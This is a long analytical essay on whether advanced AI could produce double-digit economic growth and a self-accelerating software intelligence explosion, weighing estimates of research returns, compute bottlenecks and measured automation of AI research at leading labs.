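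It is hard to know which is more likely. Today's spending on teachers, waiters and nurses shows how much people value the service, but a machine has rarely been able to offer the same service at a small fraction of the price. If one could, some buyers who now say they want a person might change their minds.

#### Enough demand

Many people worry that automation would destroy the wages people need to buy what the machines produce. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, found no discussion of such a collapse in demand in the economic papers behind the main growth forecasts. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a less obvious problem, in which large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment. This could shrink the consumer market, so AI companies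 would earn less from new products and have less reason to innovate.

Lost wages do not necessarily reduce total demand, because the income from the machines goes to their owners. If the owners spend it on more machines, that is also demand, and the models that predict the fastest growth depend on this kind of investment. If growth were explosive, the consumer market would not stay small for long either. If investment rose from 20% to 50% of output, consumer spending would immediately fall by more than a third, but with output growing by 30% a year it would recover in less than two years.

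The danger is greater before fast growth begins, because workers might lose their wages and cut their spending while investors were still unsure that new factories would be profitable. Such a slump could delay explosive growth, and governments could limit the slump by supporting the incomes of people who lose their jobs.

The economist Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that nearly all studies of AI and growth start from what AI could produce, and few ask what people would want from it. This is a fair criticism of short-term forecasts. The objection matters less if AI could also make more of what people already want, such as housing and medical care, but those depend on the physical and human tasks that may be slowest to automate.

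#### No costly cyberattacks

Weak links can also make accidents and attacks more damaging. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can cause losses far greater than that link's own value, for example if criminals used AI to hack the financial system. Such harm could come before most of AI's benefits.

Attacks are a less convincing obstacle to double-digit growth than slow adoption. A single attack lowers output, but growth can then be faster than usual while the economy recovers. To hold growth at 10% when it would otherwise have been 15%, the share of output lost to attacks would have to rise by several percentage points every year. Fear of attacks might slow growth more, if it led banks or power companies to keep AI out of their systems.

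#### Explosive progress in technology

Moll and Imas's remaining condition, explosive technological progress, is stricter than it needs to be. If machines did all production and were cheap enough, they could multiply fast enough to push growth above 10% without any improvement in technology. An economy that met the conditions on adoption, spending and demand might therefore not need explosive progress as well. Automated research would still make double-digit growth much more likely, particularly by making robots cheaper, but tasks within AI research that only humans can do could delay that automation too.

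Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI. For example, several more years of healthy life could be worth a great deal to people without adding much to measured output.

### Could regulation stop it?

Governments can require by law that humans do a task, even if machines could do it. For example, they could require a licensed doctor to approve every prescription. They could also refuse permission for new power stations and factories. In the weak-link model, such restrictions have large effects if they cover tasks that everything else depends on.

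Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a serious but not decisive objection. A restriction in one country does not stop growth in another, and a country that allowed explosive growth would soon produce most of the world's output. Suppose a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would pass 10% after about eight years, and the country would produce more than everyone else combined after about 13. Seeing this, other governments would have strong economic and military reasons to relax their own rules.

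The example assumes that the fast-growing country can get the chips, machinery and raw materials it needs. Few countries could produce all of these alone, so a small group of governments that controlled important supplies could slow the others down. Regulation could therefore prevent explosive growth for a long time if the main suppliers agreed on it, but rules in a single country would mostly determine where the growth happened.

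## Do diminishing returns stop AI from accelerating its own research?

Suppose AI systems can do every part of AI research. Better software would then enlarge the AI workforce, but each improvement would also use up some of the easier ideas. To see which effect is stronger, researchers usually assume a fixed stock of chips and ask whether software could drive its own progress. If it could, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration from better algorithms, data and code alone.

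### From one doubling to the next

If research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 8 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes about 16% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take about 50 months in total (8 + 6.7 + 5.7 + …).

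| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 9.3 years | 28 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.7 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 | 16% shorter | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |

When r is 0.8, progress slows only gradually. If a fixed team of people did the research instead, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last, and a 1,000-fold improvement would take 50 years. Automation could therefore speed up AI progress a great deal even with r below 1. The threshold of 1 only determines whether progress then keeps getting faster without more chips.

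Some papers use r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, the exponent in the equation for dA/dt. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. In the example with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### Ideas get harder to find, even in fields that race ahead

Economists can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. When research effort rises steadily, technology eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times a technology doubles when the research effort devoted to it doubles. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, this effort is cumulative, so hiring twice as many people tomorrow does not double the level of technology overnight.

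*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known measurements. It measures US research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the pay of college-educated men, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. This effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. Growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 41. At an r of about 0.32, doubling research effort raises technology by only 25%.

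The estimate of r for computer chips is very different. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. Doubling that number now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Since growth was steady, research effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year to make up for the fall. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

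Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, and Bloom and colleagues found the same for crop yields, medical treatments and most of the firms they studied. These findings show that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1, because a technology can get much harder to improve and still improve a great deal with extra research. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out a software explosion.

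Bloom's team counted all research spending, including equipment, but only the labour would grow in a software explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which cuts r for chips from about 5 to about 3. The economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors, but deny that this proves researchers have become less productive.

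### Counting papers, counting staff

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the same approach to software, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers update often. They measured how much less computing each new version needed to play as well as earlier ones. Chess has unusually good data because programs have ratings for every date, not just an average rate of improvement.

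Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list early estimates of r as 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for general problem-solving programs. Only the chess estimate is below 1, and none of the estimates is for language models.

The estimates also depend on whom one counts as a researcher. For chess, one could count only the few people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group usually grows faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

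In a later paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, including language models. They measured output as software efficiency, meaning how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given standard, and input as the number of research papers published each year, taken from a public database. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they assumed that progress had been constant and used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a range of plausible starting values.

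Chan and colleagues' central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) extend well below 1, to about 0.7 and 0.4 respectively.

Ho and Whitfill then re-estimated r for language models, using a single company's resources as the input instead. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. They gave computing a two-thirds weight, in line with its share of research spending. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of the combined inputs gives an r of about 0.96.

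So two reasonable ways of measuring effort in the same field put r on opposite sides of the threshold. Neither is clearly better. Counting papers leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models borrowed from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the outside researchers whose work OpenAI used. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, including it would raise the estimate based on OpenAI's staff. Both estimates would fall to about a third of their size if software research depends on growing amounts of computing for experiments as heavily as Ho and Whitfill think it might.

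*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to efficiency research at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

### How fast and how far

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case in 2025 that r could plausibly be high enough for a software intelligence explosion. They proposed a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing for experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then tried to work out how dramatic an explosion would be in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025)

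They started from the estimate for image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Some improvements come after a model's initial training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger systems on which to try new methods | 1.7 |
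| Some of the easy gains are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Each step involves a good deal of judgement, and the first matters most. It doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of how much people's productivity rises with ability. Without it, the final figure would be about 0.6. They also made an estimate that ignores gains in capability and got 1 to 2, but it leaves out all three downward adjustments in the table.

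The simulated explosion begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The AI systems would still duplicate one another's work and have to share the computing power needed for experiments. The evidence for this speed-up includes a survey of just five AI researchers.

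Drawing values at random from these ranges, they found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. They attribute half of recent progress to growth in computing but hold the amount of computing fixed, so three years of AI progress would require six years' worth of software progress. They think thirty years of progress in one would probably require a completely new approach to AI.

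In the typical simulation, most of the speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. With r at 1.2 and the other parameters at their median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The first year can also be very fast when r is below 1. If r were 0.6, progress would be slowing by the strict test, since each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before. But after an eightfold jump, software would still double about 12 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace.

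Chan and colleagues calculate how much the loop alone could accelerate progress, leaving out the initial jump. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

This calculation probably overstates the speed of the acceleration. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that r is roughly right even if λ and β are both too high, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not just on their ratio. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the figure Davidson and Houlden use to account for duplicated effort, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years and requires software to improve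 about a millionfold, instead of about 370-fold.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for doubting that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this would require intelligence to grow very fast for a long time, and that leading defenders of the hypothesis, such as Chalmers, have given too little reason to expect such growth. Three of the paper's five objections apply to the feedback loop of ideas and research labour, while the other two, bottlenecks and physical constraints, concern what would happen outside it.

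One objection is that sustained accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Supporters can answer that the model has no neutral default. Once AI does all the research, steady exponential progress requires r to be exactly 1, so a forecaster has to expect either some acceleration or some slowdown. This answers only part of the objection, because for intelligence to grow by orders of magnitude, either r must stay above 1 for a long time or the initial jump must be very large. The evidence for either is much weaker than the evidence that r might be above 1 today.

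Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing the growing number of researchers behind chip progress. The example supports that claim, but it is poor evidence that progress must slow down, because r was about 5 for chip research. If better chips had supplied all the extra researchers, growth would have accelerated sharply.

The third objection is that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in what computers can do. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings and in the accuracy of weather forecasts. Intelligence might follow the same pattern, so even explosive growth in software efficiency would make AI only gradually smarter.

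A straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another, which is part of the answer. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in their games, whether both are beginners or masters. Equal steps in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. The growth models avoid this problem by using efficiency, which doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence.

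That answer works for an explosion in the amount of research labour, but not for an explosion in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If numbers cannot make up for ability, the model needs an estimate of how much a more capable AI adds to research, and nobody has measured that well. It could add more than the models assume, because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Or intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case r would be lower if it measured intelligence. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against claims about how intelligent AI would become than against the claim that AI research would speed up.

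### How much the thin data can support

The estimates above come from little data and a model that nobody has tested at the speed of a software explosion. Economists developed the ideas equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but a software explosion would multiply that effort many times over within a few years.

Past data also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, whereas a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. Some of the best software ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, greatly improves large models but helps small ones relatively little. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may credit software research with gains that researchers could not have made on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli reports that estimates of the rate of software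 progress vary by a factor of ten, and calculates that knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion would happen.

Supporters reply that some of the errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and ignore later improvements, such as teaching it to reason at length or to use tools. Including them would raise the measured output. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments, so a fixed stock of chips would limit research less than it has in the past.

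This is a good reason not to treat the data as evidence against an explosion, but it doesn't make them strong evidence for one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop would accelerate at about 50%. Davidson and Houlden put it at about 60%, and a software explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. These estimates are better treated as one uncertain judgement than as three independent results. Davidson worked on the first two, which both start from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, and all three use the same basic equation.

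Experiments and company data could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They also propose testing how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. They admit that some tests would need as much computing as a leading company uses to train its best model, which few outsiders could afford. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, since outsiders cannot estimate r properly without those figures.

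### Will the easy gains run out?

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve forever on the same chips. People disagree about how soon that will happen.

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at a ceiling. They estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this improvement between 100-fold and a millionfold. They also argue that AI could learn far more efficiently than people, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to build the brain out of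 slow cells. Overall, they guess that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient.

These numbers are much larger than anything on record. The efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 has risen 700-fold since 2019, which is less than 10^3. Davidson and Houlden accept that estimating the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork.

On their assumptions, if r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 and acceleration ends after software has completed a sixth of the doublings between today's efficiency and the ceiling. By then, training would be about 70 times more efficient if the ceiling is 10^11 times today's efficiency, the middle of their range, or ten times more efficient if the ceiling is 10^6. At the other extreme, with r starting at 3.6 and the ceiling at 10^11, acceleration would continue until training was nearly 100 million times more efficient. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt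 that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain.

Chips show that returns can stay high for a long time. Transistor numbers doubled more than 20 times, a more than millionfold increase, before diminishing returns ended their rapid growth, and r averaged about 5 over that period. But chips are famous because they improved for so long, so using them as an example makes long runs look more common than they are. Most of the economy has had a much lower r. Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like an average field as it matures, so they lowered their estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2.

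The easy gains might also be gone before full automation arrives, because AI systems that can do only part of the research will already have sped it up and used up the best remaining ideas. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a version of their model in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from about 18% to 32%. These results are weaker evidence against the concern than they seem, because the gradual version starts earlier, when the model assumes that r is still 1.7 and the ceiling is further away. Davidson and Houlden suspect that these more generous assumptions explain the increase.

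## Can AI research keep accelerating while human tasks and computing power stay scarce?

The estimates of r assume that AI does all the research. In practice, companies are automating AI research piece by piece, and people may have to choose its direction and judge ambiguous results for some time. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. A shortage of people or computing power could therefore limit the acceleration.

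### More tasks, and more work from each chip

The ideas equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Better AI helps research in two ways:

- **Capability:** AI can do a larger share of the tasks.
- **Efficiency:** on the tasks AI can already do, it gets more done with the same computing power.

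The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. The tasks combine in the same way as tasks in the weak-link models of the economy, with σ below 1, so the scarce ones limit the total. At σ = 0.5 the formula for research output is simple:

R = 1 / (a²/X + (1−a)²/L)

Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour and L is the amount of human labour. If there is so little AI labour per automated task that people would be more useful helping with those tasks, they do so, and R is L + X. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the people could produce alone.

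| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times as much AI labour as human | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, no amount of AI labour raises output more than fourfold, because people still have to do the other half. When there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% raises output very little, because the same AI workforce is spread across more tasks.

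Both kinds of progress are therefore necessary. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if efficiency improves too slowly, the AI workforce doesn't grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

To state the conditions exactly, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises AI's research output per unit of computing by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ% (mu). A software intelligence explosion then requires both of these:

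efficiency returns = λ·η/β > 1

capability returns = λ·μ/((1−σ)·β) > 1

Efficiency returns and capability returns both work like r. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough.

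### Capability looks fast enough, and efficiency is on the edge

Tadepalli estimates each kind of returns by dividing a growth rate by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli measures that effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have risen about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the growth in staff. The estimate with the most weight is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Two others, based on the training of language and vision models, are roughly 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold. The fourth counts only improvements that help models of every size, and is just 9% a year.

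Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that time horizons doubled about every 131 days from 2023. To turn this into a share of research work, Tadepalli used the spread of working hours across short and long tasks in METR's collection, and found that with each doubling, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

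| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of them, while capability alone did so in only 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it is the share of random draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

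The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty because the four estimates differ so much. Using only the price-based estimate would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, while using only the slowest would give about 0.1.

The capability estimate is higher but also rests on little evidence. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had started from tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would have automated only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would have been about 1.4. No one has measured σ for AI research, so the model uses a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. Even at σ = 0, capability returns would still be about 1.3.

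### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues consider that computing power for experiments and for training new models could also run short. Researchers can seldom predict whether a new training method will work, so they have to train a model to find out. If AI produced a thousand times as many ideas with the same stock of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

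How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of computing power and researchers, who may be people or AI systems. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs changes the condition for an explosion:

- **Above 1:** more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. An explosion requires r above 1, as before.
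- **Exactly 1:** r has to be higher. If computing carries two-thirds of the weight in research, r must exceed 3.
- **Below 1:** the fixed supply of computing puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

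To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They measured how much more computing the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

Their first version simply counts computing power. Computing had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if it could easily replace people. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

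The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. As those models grow, the same computing power allows fewer such experiments. If the price of a calculation halves but a leading model needs ten times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of spending to them, which suggests that companies needed them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

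The two versions give opposite answers because researchers need a quantity of calculations in one and a number of full-size experiments in the other. The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company had used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

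The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89, which is below the threshold, when the price of computing is calculated differently. The second estimate stays close to zero or below in every test, but all the tests use poor data on research computing.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

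Researchers would not need many full-size tests if they could learn what they need from small models, and to some extent they already can. Chan and colleagues point to studies of "scaling laws", in which researchers train a series of small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to estimate the performance of much larger ones.

The main reason for doubt is that many good ideas show little benefit at small scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that grow with model size contributed a factor of 2,700, while those that work equally well at any size contributed only about 2.6. Someone comparing methods on one small model could have missed most of that progress.

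But Gundlach's team got these numbers by retraining older model designs with and without particular improvements, then extrapolating from these smaller models to the largest ones. An improvement whose benefit grows with model size may produce a steeper curve across a series of small experiments, even if it hardly helps any one of the small models. However, it is easier to find such a curve for a method already known to work than to pick out the next transformer from thousands of candidates.

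Whitfill and Wu's model also implies that experiments would stop limiting an intelligence explosion only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests as the number of researchers grew. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many, but that very large gain would happen only once.

More efficient software would not necessarily help either. Chan and colleagues list experiments that need less computing power as one possible way around the bottleneck. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a better algorithm makes the leading models and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of full-size tests does not change. Reducing the computing power each experiment needs would help only if researchers could keep testing at a fixed scale while the leading models advanced.

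### How much AI research is already automated

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

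These are mostly tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies train models on many such problems because a model can try repeatedly and learn from each success, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. METR therefore also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

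AI companies' records of their own work show equally uneven results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users.

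Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show an even faster change. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% is a much better guide to research than the share of code, because Anthropic sorts its work on models into 378 categories and weights each by the staff time spent on it.

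There is some evidence that AI can also help with judgement. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work, and that AI has found better solutions than people to one problem in AI safety research. They also note that GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

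### Why an automated task is not a speed-up

None of these shares measures how much faster AI is improving. If AI writes 80% of the code, researchers may still spend most of their time deciding what to build, waiting for results and working out what went wrong. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Hours of AI work are no better as a measure. By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how many discoveries or better models resulted. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of usage, because research has many possible bottlenecks (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, 2026).

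A rough calculation shows how much smaller the speed-up can be. Suppose AI did Anthropic's 26% instantly and for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining 74%:

1. Research output would rise at most 1.35-fold if σ is 0, or 2.2-fold at Tadepalli's 0.61.
2. With λ at 0.6, software progress would be 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.
3. If half of all AI progress comes from growth in computing power, AI as a whole would improve 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

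The calculation shows only what the 26% implies. It leaves out the help AI gives with tasks that people still lead, which could be considerable, so the total speed-up could be larger.

### What the speed-up has been so far

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up work would be to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. METR tried this with software developers, but concluded in February 2026 that its newer trial gave an unreliable answer (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken.

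Asking people is easier but less reliable. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they did so because they remembered its earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

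The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

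This estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That range is close to what the 26% implies. If METR is right, AI must be helping a great deal with work that people still lead, or the index must exaggerate the change.

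Outsiders cannot easily tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

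Progress may also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. People could have produced that acceleration by inventing a better way to train models, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

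The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI is speeding up AI research, probably by more than a few per cent. It does not show a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic has been adding staff and chips throughout. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, though they believe newer systems are getting close.

### Does a faster time-horizon trend make an explosion likelier?

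Tadepalli's calculation used a doubling time for time horizons of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Replacing it with METR's newer figure of 3.6 months raises capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1, while efficiency returns stay lower, at 1.07. Even if capability were certain to improve fast enough, the share of simulations with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%, because efficiency falls short in the other 44%. In the model, learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

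But these conditions describe the long run, and a different constraint may be tighter today. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, whereas leading companies employ only thousands. If AI labour outnumbered people by 1,000 to one, then at Tadepalli's σ the tasks left to people would limit research until AI could do about 93% of research tasks. Up to that point, faster growth in capability would speed up research a great deal, whatever happened to efficiency. The newer trend therefore suggests that a large speed-up will come sooner, provided that experiments do not hold it back, but it is only weak evidence that the speed-up would reinforce itself afterwards.

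Computing power for AI labour is already expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If longer tasks need much more computing, AI may be able to do a task long before a company can afford to use it for every task of that kind.

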